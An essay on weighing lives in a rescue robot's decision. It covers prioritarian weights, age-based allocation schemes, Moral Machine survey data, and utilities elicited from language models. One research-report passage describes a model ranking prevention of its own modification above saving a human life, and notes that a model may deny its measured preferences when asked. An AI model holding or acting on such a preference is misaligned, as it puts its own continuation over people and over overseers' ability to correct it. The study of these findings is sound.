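Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, offers a way to value the life that is saved. Adler gives the standard formulation in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*. A utilitarian adds up people's lifetime well-being, while a prioritarian first puts each person's lifetime well-being through a function that always rises but becomes less steep, then adds up the results.

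In the river, lifespan can stand in for lifetime well-being. Let V(x) be the value of a life that lasts x years, and let its slope at x be x^(−k). The number k sets the strength of the priority. At k = 0, every year counts equally. At k = 1, V(x) is the natural logarithm of x, so extending a life from 10 years to 20 is worth as much as extending one from 40 to 80. Otherwise V(x) = x^(1−k)/(1−k). The value of the girl's survival relative to Spooner's is:

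ratio = [V(80) − V(12)] / [V(80) − V(35)]

At k = 1, the ratio is ln(80/12) divided by ln(80/35), or about 2.3. It is 1.5 at k = 0, 1.8 at k = 0.5 and 4.4 at k = 2, and it reaches the break-even weight when k is about 1.9.

Moderate priority has some support. In *Fair innings?*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) study how much utilitarians and prioritarians should value small reductions in people's risk of death. In a simulation using US data on survival and income, they found that a moderately curved function matches common moral judgements about saving lives, since it puts the young first and makes income irrelevant. A general preference for the young can settle a choice between equal reductions in risk, but it is not enough in the river case, where the robot would reduce the adult's risk of death four times as much as the child's.

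A k of 1.9 is a strong priority. One more year for someone who would otherwise die at 12 counts 7.6 times as much as one more year for someone who would otherwise die at 35. A robot with a slightly higher k would save one 12-year-old and let four 35-year-olds die, even if it were certain of success either way. Any measure that gives the girl's life a weight above 4.09, so that the robot goes to her, has the same consequence if the robot adds up the value of the lives it saves. Anyone who agrees with Harris about the 15-year-old and the two 45-year-olds will find this consequence much worse.

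The formula also gives enormous priority to infants. With k at 1.9, saving a one-year-old is worth about 11 times as much as saving the 12-year-old and 46 times as much as saving Spooner. A one-year-old with a 1% chance of survival would take priority over either of them. The value of saving a newborn is infinite, as it is for any k of 1 or more. A designer could limit this by making the function less steep at very young ages, but would then have to justify treating babies differently from 12-year-olds.

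The result also depends on when the robot applies the function. The ratios above come from valuing each possible lifespan and then multiplying by its probability. Some prioritarians would instead apply the function to each person's expected lifespan. Going to the girl raises her expected lifespan from 12 years to about 19.5, and going to Spooner raises his from 35 to about 55. At k = 1, her increase is worth slightly more than his (0.48 against 0.46), so the robot should go to her. This version favours people with poor prospects, which may be what some of Spooner's sympathisers want. But it isn't expected utility as defined earlier, because doubling someone's chance of survival no longer doubles the value of trying to save them.

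### Why some measures rank young adults above children

Persad and colleagues also think that the death of a 20-year-old woman is worse than that of a two-month-old girl, although the baby has had less life. The complete lives system they propose gives priority to young people who have not yet lived a full life, but less to the very young. It also takes into account prognosis and the number of lives saved, uses lotteries, and in public health emergencies gives priority to people who can help save others.

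Persad and colleagues' curve of priority by age is highest between roughly 15 and 40 and lower for the youngest and oldest. Spooner, at 35, is in the top group, and the girl, at 12, is just below it. They label the vertical axis only with "minimum" and "maximum", so the curve doesn't provide a weight for either person. But age gives the girl no advantage over Spooner, and prognosis counts against her. They say that a young person with a poor prognosis has had few years but lacks the potential for a complete life, and they include prognosis partly to avoid spending too much on such patients.

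Persad and colleagues give two reasons for putting adolescents and young adults ahead of infants. The older group has received years of education and care, which an early death would waste. They have also developed personalities and formed long-term plans that take a full life to carry out. In *Complete Lives in the Balance*, a reply to their critics, Persad and colleagues explain that priority based on investment rises until young adulthood, while priority based on youth falls with age. Combining the two, with more weight on investment, produces a priority curve like theirs.

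These reasons are much stronger against a baby than against a 12-year-old, who has had years of schooling and can make plans. The system could also be accused of discriminating against children. Persad and colleagues defend giving younger people priority over the old by noting that every 65-year-old was once 25. That defense doesn't apply to the girl, who has never been 25 and won't be if nobody rescues her.

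The philosopher Jeff McMahan has another explanation of why an infant's death seems less bad. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he measures the loss by the strength of the victim's interest, at the time, in continuing to live. The strength of this "time-relative interest" depends on how much good the future would contain and on how closely memories, intentions and character connect the person now with the person who would enjoy it. A newborn has almost no such connections to her adult self, so her interest in a long future is weak.

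McMahan offers no formula, but his account cannot produce a ratio near 4.09 between the value of the girl's life and Spooner's. Weak connections to her future can only reduce the value of her remaining 68 years. If they reduce it by at least the same proportion as Spooner's connections reduce the value of his years, the ratio is at most 1.51. If her connections were about a third weaker than his, the ratio would fall to 1.

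Time-relative interests are also hard to build into a fixed utility function. Suppose a doctor can postpone a baby's death until she is 20. At 20 she would have a much stronger interest in living than she has now, so a machine that scored outcomes by how bad each death was for its victim would rank letting her die now above treating her, even though treatment would give her 20 years of life. McMahan's account compares people's interests at the moment of choice, and those interests change as people grow up.

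### What the measures give, and Grau's suggestion

The table applies each measure to the two people in the river. The third column gives the chance of survival at which rescuing the child would tie with rescuing the adult, whose chance is 45%.

| Measure | Value of child's survival relative to adult's | Chance the child needs | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lives | 1 | 45% | Adult |
| Life-years, or QALYs in full health | 1.51 | 30% | Adult |
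| Life-years discounted at 3% | 1.17 | 38% | Adult |
| DALY age weights | 1.77 | 25% | Adult |
| DALY age weights, discounted at 3% | 1.41 | 32% | Adult |
| Expected number reaching 70 | 1 | 45% | Adult |
| Fair innings weight of 70 ÷ age | 4.41 | 10% | Child |
| Complete lives | No figure; no age advantage for the child | No figure | Adult |
| Time-relative interests | At most 1.51 | At least 30% | Adult |
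| Prioritarian, k = 0.5 | 1.81 | 25% | Adult |
| Prioritarian, k = 1 | 2.29 | 20% | Adult |
| Prioritarian, k = 2 | 4.41 | 10% | Child |

So a robot that values each life with a single number can favour the child, but only if it gives strong priority to people who have lived only a short time. Counting the years ahead of her is not enough, whether or not the robot weights them by age.

This is a problem for the first of Grau's two readings of Spooner's complaint, on which the girl's survival might have been worth enough to offset her poor odds. Rescuing Spooner is worth about 20 expected life-years. The girl has only an 11% chance of survival, so her survival would have to be worth about 184 years like his to match that, but she would live for only 68. The other 116 would have to come from her being happier than he is, or from the grief her survival would spare other people. If they came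 from her happiness alone, each of her years would have to be about 2.7 times as good as each of his. That's possible, since Spooner is unhappy, but the robot has no way to determine this during the rescue.

Counting friends and relatives might close some of the gap, but it would also favour popular people over lonely ones. Persad and colleagues recall that in the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth and number of dependants. Critics objected that the policy favoured parents and churchgoers, and that a solitary person like the writer Henry David Thoreau would have stood little chance. Spooner, who has exes and one grandmother, would also have fared badly. A designer who wants the robot to save the girl would do better to argue that she comes first because she has had so little of her life. This is a claim about fairness and does not depend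 on how happy either of them would be.

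## Learning the weights from people's choices and from text

Philosophers disagree about how much a child's life should count compared with an adult's, so a designer might prefer to find out what most people think and build that into the robot. The usual way is to show people many pairs of options, record which ones they pick, and calculate the weights that best explain their choices. Researchers have recently done the same with language models, the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots, and found that the models' answers imply weights for human lives that nobody explicitly gave them.

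### From choices to scores

The simplest method gives each option a score, s, and assumes that an option with a higher score wins more often:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time, and the bigger the gap, the more often the higher-scoring option is chosen. Researchers fit the scores to people's choices as engineers fit a survival model to past casualties. If 80 out of 100 people would save the child rather than the adult when either rescue is sure to succeed, the child's score is higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

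Undoing the logarithm gives a ratio of 4, but this ratio measures how much people agree, so it doesn't show that they value the child's life four times as much as the adult's. If all 100 people thought the child's life was worth just 1% more, all 100 would save her and the ratio would be infinite. Using the ratio as the weight on the child's life would still determine what the robot does. If 81 people had chosen the child, the ratio would be 4.26, which is above the break-even weight of 4.09, and the robot would go to the girl.

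To find the weight itself, researchers have to make people give something up for the child. They could vary the chances of success and fit a slightly longer formula:

P(child chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−β[ln w + ln(p_child / p_adult)])

Here w is the weight on the child's life, the p's are the two chances of survival, and β is how reliably people pick the option that scores higher on their own weights. If both rescues are certain, the second logarithm is zero and researchers can learn only β × ln w from the answers. An 80% majority for the child then fits a weight of 1.3 if β is 5, and a weight of 16 if β is 0.5. When the chances vary, researchers can look for the point at which people split evenly. At that point, w equals the adult's chance of survival divided by the child's.

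### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of choices between lives comes from the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click on the outcome they think is better. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes children, elderly people, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

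Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six features, with two dilemmas each for gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The site also randomly varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma was completely random.

Awad and colleagues then calculated how much each feature changed the probability that users would spare a character. For age, the gap was 49 percentage points, so users spared the younger side about 75% of the time and the older side about 25%. The preference for sparing the young was one of the three strongest, along with sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

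That figure compares the young with the elderly, and Spooner is 35. In a second analysis, which is closer to the river case, users spared a girl who was alone on her side of the dilemma 15 percentage points more often than they spared a lone adult. So users did prefer a child to an ordinary adult, but much less strongly than they preferred the young to the elderly.

Neither figure can serve as the weight in the robot's calculation. Every outcome on the site was certain, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable, so no user had to choose between a likely rescue of an adult and an unlikely rescue of a child. The groups varied in size, so a designer could in principle work out how many adults people would sacrifice for one child, but the published results give the average effect of each feature instead.

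These preferences also vary by region. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their preferences into three clusters: Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (including Latin America and France). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. It was also weaker in countries with collectivist cultures, which place more emphasis on respect for older people. Differences between individuals mattered less. Among the 492,921 users who filled in a survey about themselves, no split by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion reversed any of the preferences.

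The users were volunteers who found the site online, so they don't represent their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues say policymakers shouldn't treat the data as the final word on what societies want. They add that the sample probably resembles the tech-savvy people who would buy self-driving cars first. That resemblance is less useful for a rescue robot, which would serve everyone who falls into a river.

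### Letting people choose equality

The Moral Machine gave users no way to say that the car should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that this omission created much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They surveyed 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. One group had to choose between killing one kind of person and killing another, as on the Moral Machine, and their answers closely matched its results. The other group could also choose to treat both kinds of people equally, and most did. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of the second group chose to treat them equally. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally.

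Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, to test whether the third option had been popular only because it left out the word "kill". They reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but on lawbreaking, 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred to allow cars on the road that considered only things like the number of people at risk, over cars that also considered age, gender and status.

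The Moral Machine researchers defended their results in a reply to Bigman and Gray. They pointed out that the third option could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds far less attractive. They also noted that the rewording in the second study reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

The reply also included new data from sliders that Moral Machine users could set for each feature after finishing a session. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the answers on age still leaned clearly towards the young, and equality was not the most common position. Users had tended to spare high-status characters in the dilemmas, but when they could state a preference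 about social status directly, they mostly chose equality.

The sliders let users ask for equality, which addresses the complaint that they couldn't do so before. But each slider started at a position the site had estimated from the user's earlier choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. The researchers partly dealt with this by also analysing only the sliders that users had moved, and found the same pattern. The users were still the same volunteers as before, whereas Bigman and Gray's main samples roughly matched the US and UK populations. It's hard to say which method better measures what people think about age, and some people may not have a settled view.

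The disagreement matters for a designer because the same answers can give different weights, depending on how the calculation handles people who want equality. Suppose 80 of 100 people ask for equal treatment and the other 20 would save the child. Counting each request for equality as half a vote for each side gives the child 60 votes and the adult 40, a Bradley–Terry ratio of 1.5. Leaving those 80 people out gives 20 votes to 0 and an infinite ratio. Following the majority gives a weight of 1.

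Equal treatment is also ambiguous when the chances of survival differ. If it means giving both lives a weight of 1, the robot goes to the adult because his 45% chance of survival is higher. If it means giving both people the same chance of rescue, the robot should toss a coin. Bigman and Gray's participants chose between groups whose fates were certain, so their answers fit both readings.

### From survey answers to kidney matches

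In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and colleagues put people's choices into an allocation algorithm. Kidney exchanges help patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. The algorithm finds swaps between such pairs, so that each patient receives a kidney from the other patient's donor. Existing algorithms look for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but several sets often tie.

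Freedman and colleagues asked members of the public which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), in how much alcohol they drank before their diagnosis, and in whether they had another serious health problem. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, which gave each type of patient a score, and used the scores to choose between sets of kidney swaps that allowed the same number of transplants. In simulations, this changed which patients received kidneys without reducing how many did.

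Using the scores only to break ties limits the harm they can cause. A robot that followed the same rule would first compare the expected number of survivors, so it would go to Spooner whatever the public thought about age. The scores would matter only if he and the girl had equal chances of survival.

The size of the scores still matters within a tie because the algorithm adds them up. Two patients who score 1.0 and 0.1 beat two patients who score 0.5 each, by 1.1 to 1.0. That is reasonable if a transplant for a patient who scores 1.0 is worth twice as much as one for a patient who scores 0.5. But Bradley–Terry scores of 1.0 and 0.5 only show that people chose the first patient about twice as often as the second.

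### Adding up or protecting the worst off

People's choices can also reveal how they think a machine should balance one person's interests against another's. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked online participants to pick one of four drinks for two hotel guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each drink. In one example, the guests' combined enjoyment of the four drinks was 7, 13, 15 and 14, while the less happy guest's enjoyment was 3, 5, 4 and 2. Someone who adds up utilities would serve the third drink, while someone who wants to protect the worse-off guest would serve the second.

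Each participant made 20 such choices, in one of five versions of the task with 33 to 36 people each. Gates and colleagues compared four rules: maximise the total, maximise the lowest score, keep the scores close together, or make one guest as happy as possible. They then inferred a weight for each rule with a model much like Bradley–Terry, in which the better an option does on the rules people care about, the more often they pick it. When they fitted one set of weights to all the choices in each version, maximising the lowest score received all the weight in four of the five. It made no difference whether the manager was a human or a robot, or whether the guests were friends or strangers.

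The fifth version told participants that they were one of the two guests but not which one. This is a small-scale version of the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device for making people judge a society without knowing their own place in it. The weights were almost even, at 0.52 on protecting the worse-off guest and 0.48 on the total. Rawls expected people behind the veil to put the worst off first, but these participants moved towards favouring the total, which makes sense for someone who is equally likely to be either guest and wants the best drink on average.

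Suppose utility is the number of years a person lives. In the river, a robot that added up the years would go to Spooner, while one that maximized the expected length of the shorter life would go to the girl. If the robot goes to Spooner, the girl dies at 12 whether or not it saves him, so the shorter life is always 12 years. If it goes to the girl and saves her, the shorter life is Spooner's 35 years. Going to her therefore raises the expected length of the shorter life from 12 years to about 14.5. Even a 1% chance of saving her would raise it above 12, so a robot following this rule would go to her however poor her odds.

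The drinks experiment shows that a designer can't assume people want a machine to add up utilities just because adding them up is convenient. Few people would accept a rule that gives up a man's 45% chance of survival for a girl's 1%, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone does, because both guests liked every drink to some degree and nobody risked losing much.

### Exchange rates in language models

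A rescue robot might one day take its judgements from a language model, in which case its weights would come from the model's training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed a way to measure such weights. They describe two states of the world to a model, ask which it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeat the question many times and in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They then give each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², and fit both to the answers:

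P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This Thurstonian model works much like Bradley–Terry. Its variances allow for some outcomes producing less consistent answers than others.

Mazeika and colleagues did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes. Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. The researchers conclude that these models have value systems and are not just repeating opinions from their training data.

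They then used the utilities to compare lives. For each group of people X, they estimated the utility of saving N members at several values of N, and fitted a logarithmic curve:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of numbers at which their curves reach the same utility. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and both above those in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues say that the same model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

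An exchange rate of ten sounds like an enormous bias, but a logarithmic curve can produce it from a modest one. If both groups have the same slope, a, then the rate is:

N_A / N_B = e^((b_B − b_A) / a)

The ratio depends exponentially on the gap in utility divided by the slope, so a small gap can produce a large ratio if the slope is shallow, meaning that the model's answers respond only weakly to the number of lives. The table shows this effect for a hypothetical model that compares one child with one adult, with both variances set at 1.

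| How often the model picks the child | Exchange rate at slope 1 | Exchange rate at slope 0.5 | Exchange rate at slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 adults per child | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 4.4 | 41 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 10.8 | 384 |

The model picks two lives over one about 69% of the time at a slope of 1, 60% at 0.5, and only 54% at 0.2. So a rate of 41 adults per child might come from a model that favours children only moderately but gives little weight to whether one person dies or two. That would be a serious fault in a rescue robot, but a different one from placing a huge value on children.

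The river calculation needs a weight that compares each person's survival with nobody surviving, and an exchange rate of this kind also doesn't provide that. The logarithmic curve has no value for nobody surviving, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Suppose we choose a value that makes one adult's survival worth 3 units more than nobody's. At a slope of 0.5, saving ten adults is then worth about 4.15 units. If the machine treats one child as equal to ten adults, her survival is also worth 4.15, which is only 1.38 times the adult's 3, so a robot with an exchange rate of ten would still go to Spooner.

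The two numbers are the same only if saving ten people is worth ten times as much as saving one. Many people would expect a rescue robot to value lives this way, but a logarithmic curve rules it out, because on that curve going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

### Whether the rates stay the same

Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions without any surrounding task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested how models choose while doing a task. They told each model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and that it had to choose between two outcomes to write it. A fifth version gave no task. They tested five models: two sizes of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study covers more than 1.2 million choices,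 including those from a companion experiment on how models rank countries.

The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts: the average rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. A model that ranked saving a life above receiving money in one context generally did so in the others. But 61% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two contexts. The human-life category, which covered deaths averted and years of life added in seven regions of the world, had one of the least stable orders.

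The ratios between utilities changed more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. This ratio is closer to the river weight than a rate from a logarithmic curve is. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The figure was 1.69 for the smaller Llama model and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the weight on a child's life changed by about the median amount, it could be 5 when the model was writing a news article, and the robot would save the girl, but 2 when the model was writing a school essay, and the robot would save Spooner.

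Some of the biggest swings may be less meaningful than they look, because dividing by a utility close to zero can turn a tiny change into a huge one. The changes in rank involve no division, so this doesn't explain them. Rewording the question or changing the randomness of the model's answers doesn't explain them either. When Trhlik and colleagues tested the larger Llama model in the country experiment, 10% of comparisons changed significantly after rewording and 5% after a change in randomness, compared with 37% after a change of context.

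The changes could also affect which outcome a model ranks higher. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog context and for none in the other three contexts. The researchers don't claim to know whether the model's preferences changed or whether it was guessing what the reader of each kind of text would want. Either way, the result is a problem for someone installing the model in a robot, because an emergency at a river is another context that nobody has tested.

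### Whether the rates predict behaviour

Even stable answers might not affect anything a model does outside a questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then asked the models to write competition entries in the form of essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model ranked either high, such as saving people of a nationality it favoured, or low.

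The models didn't write better when more was at stake, as they should have if the utilities worked like human motives. Other models, which judged the entries without knowing the prizes, preferred the entry with the better prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when the competition had no prize.

Telling the models to try hard improved their writing, and those entries won 76.8% of the time. Attaching a harmful outcome to winning made the writing worse, and those entries won 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated prize. So the models were able to write better, and the judges could detect differences in quality on these tasks. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent set of choices is not evidence that a model wants anything, and that odd preferences on such tests are not necessarily a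 safety concern.

That conclusion is more reassuring about a model that might secretly pursue its own goals than about one that somebody consults on whom to save. A rescue robot that described two casualties to a language model and asked it to pick one would be repeating something very close to the original test, where the utilities predict the answers well. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations, while the effects on how well they performed tasks were mixed or absent. Choosing between casualties is much more like advising someone where to donate than like writing a better essay.

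### Whether a machine should follow these choices

Awad and colleagues give a practical reason to consult the public. If people reject the rules that experts write for self-driving cars, they won't buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, and the rules will be useless. They also warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. This is a good reason for designers to learn what people think, but public acceptance doesn't make a rule just, and people have accepted many unjust ones. Awad and colleagues say that public preferences shouldn't necessarily be the main basis for policy.

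Their data include some preferences that hardly anyone would defend. Besides sparing the young, users tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall points out that they also put dogs ahead of criminals. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the site that made people choose between black and white victims. The results might well show a racial bias, but nobody would take this as a reason to build that bias into cars.

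A defender of surveys could reply that these are snap judgements, and that a designer should use people's considered views. The slider results support this reply, since users who had favoured high-status characters mostly chose equality when they could state a preference directly. But considered views can also conflict. Scientific American describes earlier research in which participants thought a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, but said they would rather buy one that put its passengers first. A designer would need some reason beyond the answers themselves to choose between them.

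They also don't settle how to combine the views of people who disagree. Suppose 60% of people give the child's life a weight of 2 and the other 40% give it a weight of 10. The average weight is 5.2, so a robot that used the average would go to the girl. If the same people voted on the river case, the 60% majority would send the robot to Spooner. Regional differences raise the same question, because a robot that used a worldwide average could favour the young more than people in Japan do and less than people in Brazil do.

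Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing a language model's values with those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that represents the population and discusses an issue before deciding. This would avoid some problems of online surveys, because members of an assembly hear objections and have to give reasons. In the experiment, however, the researchers simulated the assembly from profiles based on US census data, so no actual citizens debated or approved the result. Training a model to match the simulated assembly's preferences reduced its political bias, which shows that developers can change the weights a model has picked up.

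The case for deferring to a language model's own choices is weaker still. People who answer a survey will live with the machine and can object to it, whereas nobody chose the model's preferences, which are a by-product of training. Mazeika and colleagues treat GPT-4o's exchange rates between nationalities as a defect to correct, and surely they are right. They didn't need a survey to conclude this, because they already believed that nationality shouldn't affect the value of a person's life. A designer who keeps the public's preference for children but removes its preference for executives is relying on a similar belief about age and status. That belief needs its own defence, because the number of people who chose to save the child doesn't justify it.

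## Adding up across people, and the case for a lottery

Even if designers agreed on how much each life should count, the robot would still have to weigh one person's prospects against another's, although the girl gains nothing if Spooner survives. Some philosophers think a rescuer may not add up gains and losses across people, and others think the robot should at least draw lots. The strongest argument for adding up is a theorem from economics.

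### Harsanyi's theorem

By the 1950s, many economists had given up the idea that a society's welfare is the sum of its members' happiness, because they saw no sound way to measure and compare happiness. The economist John Harsanyi opened *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) with that criticism, but he then derived a sum from premises that don't mention adding. Epstein and Segal (1992) set them out in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. For a rescue robot they would be:

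- Each person's preferences between gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The robot's preferences between gambles meet the same axioms.
- If everyone affected is indifferent between two gambles, so is the robot. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the robot's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

W = a × U(adult) + c × U(child)

Here a and c are fixed weights. If the robot must also prefer any gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, both weights can be positive.

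The proof for two people starts from Pareto indifference, which means that the robot's score for a gamble can depend only on the two people's expected utilities. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between two gambles. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between their expected utilities for the two gambles, and the robot's score must also be halfway between its scores for them. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking) has this property for every pair of gambles.

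A critic who rejects the sum therefore has to reject at least one premise. Slightly weakening the premises doesn't help much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that slightly violates the unanimity condition is still close to a weighted sum. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) derives a sum without two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, although each person's utility may then not be a single real number.

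The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Even if each person's utility is 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, c could be above or below the break-even value of 4.09 times a. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that this kind of theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility has an independent meaning. The designer could multiply the girl's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten without changing any choice. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights, but only by adding conditions.

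The theorem also requires everyone to accept the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that it holds under risk, where the probabilities are given, but does not extend to uncertainty, where people may judge the odds differently. Spooner, for example, might well have disputed the robot's 11% estimate.

### Choosing without knowing which victim you are

Another of Harsanyi's arguments does fix the weights. In a passage that *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes, he imagines someone choosing between social arrangements with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. A rational chooser would maximise the average of everyone's utilities, which counts each person equally. Someone with an even chance of being Spooner or the girl would choose a robot that always went to the adult, because they would then survive 22.5% of the time, compared with 14% if it tossed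 a coin and 5.5% if it always went to the child.

This argument suits robots better than human bystanders, because a manufacturer sets the policy before anyone knows who will fall into the river. The philosopher John Taurek denied that a rescuer must save the larger of two groups. But according to *Save the Five*, even he accepted that people who share a rescue boat could agree in advance to use it to save as many as possible, since that policy gives each of them the best chance of benefiting.

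*Save the Five* turns this into an argument against Taurek. A die roll has put one of six people on a small island and the other five on a big one, and the rescuer doesn't know who is where. A plan that saves Alex, one of the six, only if he is on the big island gives him a 5/6 chance of being saved, while one that saves him only if he is on the small island gives him a 1/6 chance. The rescuer should clearly pick the better plan for Alex, since this choice affects nobody else. Making the same choice for all six means sending the ship to the big island.

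The argument also applies to the river case if a coin toss decided which of two strangers had the 45% chance and which had the 11%. Considering each stranger separately, the rescuer would give each a 22.5% chance by going to whoever has the better odds, compared with 5.5% by going to whoever has the worse odds.

A Taurekian can reply that the rescuer's duty changes once they know who would be left behind. *Save the Five* asks what knowledge could change it. Learning a name or seeing a photograph doesn't seem enough. Knowing the people's lives closely might be, but a robot pulling strangers from a river doesn't have that knowledge.

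The argument is weaker when people know in advance that their odds are likely to be poor. A woman with a bad heart can predict that she would usually have the lower chance of survival. A policy of rescuing the person with the better chance does little for her, and she would do better with a coin toss. She would accept the policy only if she ignored her heart condition, and she could reasonably ask why she should ignore it.

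### Diamond's coin toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, Diamond (1967) argued that a society's preferences need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. His example has two identical people, A and B, and one indivisible good. The government can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the government cares equally about both people, it must be indifferent between A and B getting the good. The independence axiom then requires it to be indifferent between giving the good to A and tossing the coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives B a fair chance.

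The same limit applies to any robot that maximises expected utility. If it goes to the adult with probability q, then:

EU(lottery) = q × EU(go to the adult) + (1 − q) × EU(go to the child)

A lottery's expected score is an average of the scores for the two rescues, so it can't be higher than the larger one. At the break-even weight, where the two rescues score equally, the lottery only ties with them.

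Epstein and Segal cite a court case as evidence that lotteries seem fair. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the crew should have drawn lots, both to put people with equal rights on an equal footing and to guard against "partiality and oppression". The second reason doesn't depend on the value of a fair chance, and it would appeal to anyone who suspected that a robot's weights contained somebody's prejudices.

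Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that if fairness is a reason to toss a coin, it seems to be an equally good reason to ignore the result and toss again, so the robot would never act. Epstein and Segal answer that this follows only if the robot disregards the first toss, because the loser has already had an even chance and no longer has an equal right to the good. They show how to update the robot's preferences so that it acts on the result, but its ranking then depends on what might have happened as well as on the outcomes still available.

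Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people would want a government to reshuffle everyone's genes at random, even though luck decided who got which. One might likewise say that the crash was already a lottery, and that it gave Spooner the better odds. Epstein and Segal partly agree, since in their model a second draw may add nothing after a fair first one. But the crash was a fair draw only if the girl was as likely as Spooner to get the better odds, and she wasn't if her chance was low because she was small.

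Epstein and Segal also drop the independence axiom and derive a formula that can favour lotteries. In its symmetrical version for two people, with u₁ and u₂ as their chances of survival, it is:

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

λ lies between 0 and 1. As it approaches 1, the formula ranks options by the total, as a utilitarian would, and lower values favour more equal chances. In the river case, the robot tosses a coin if λ is 0 and goes to the adult 62% of the time if λ is 0.1. Once λ reaches about 0.24 (0.11 divided by 0.45), the robot always goes to the adult. So even someone who values fair chances may think the odds here are too unequal for a lottery.

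### Broome on claims

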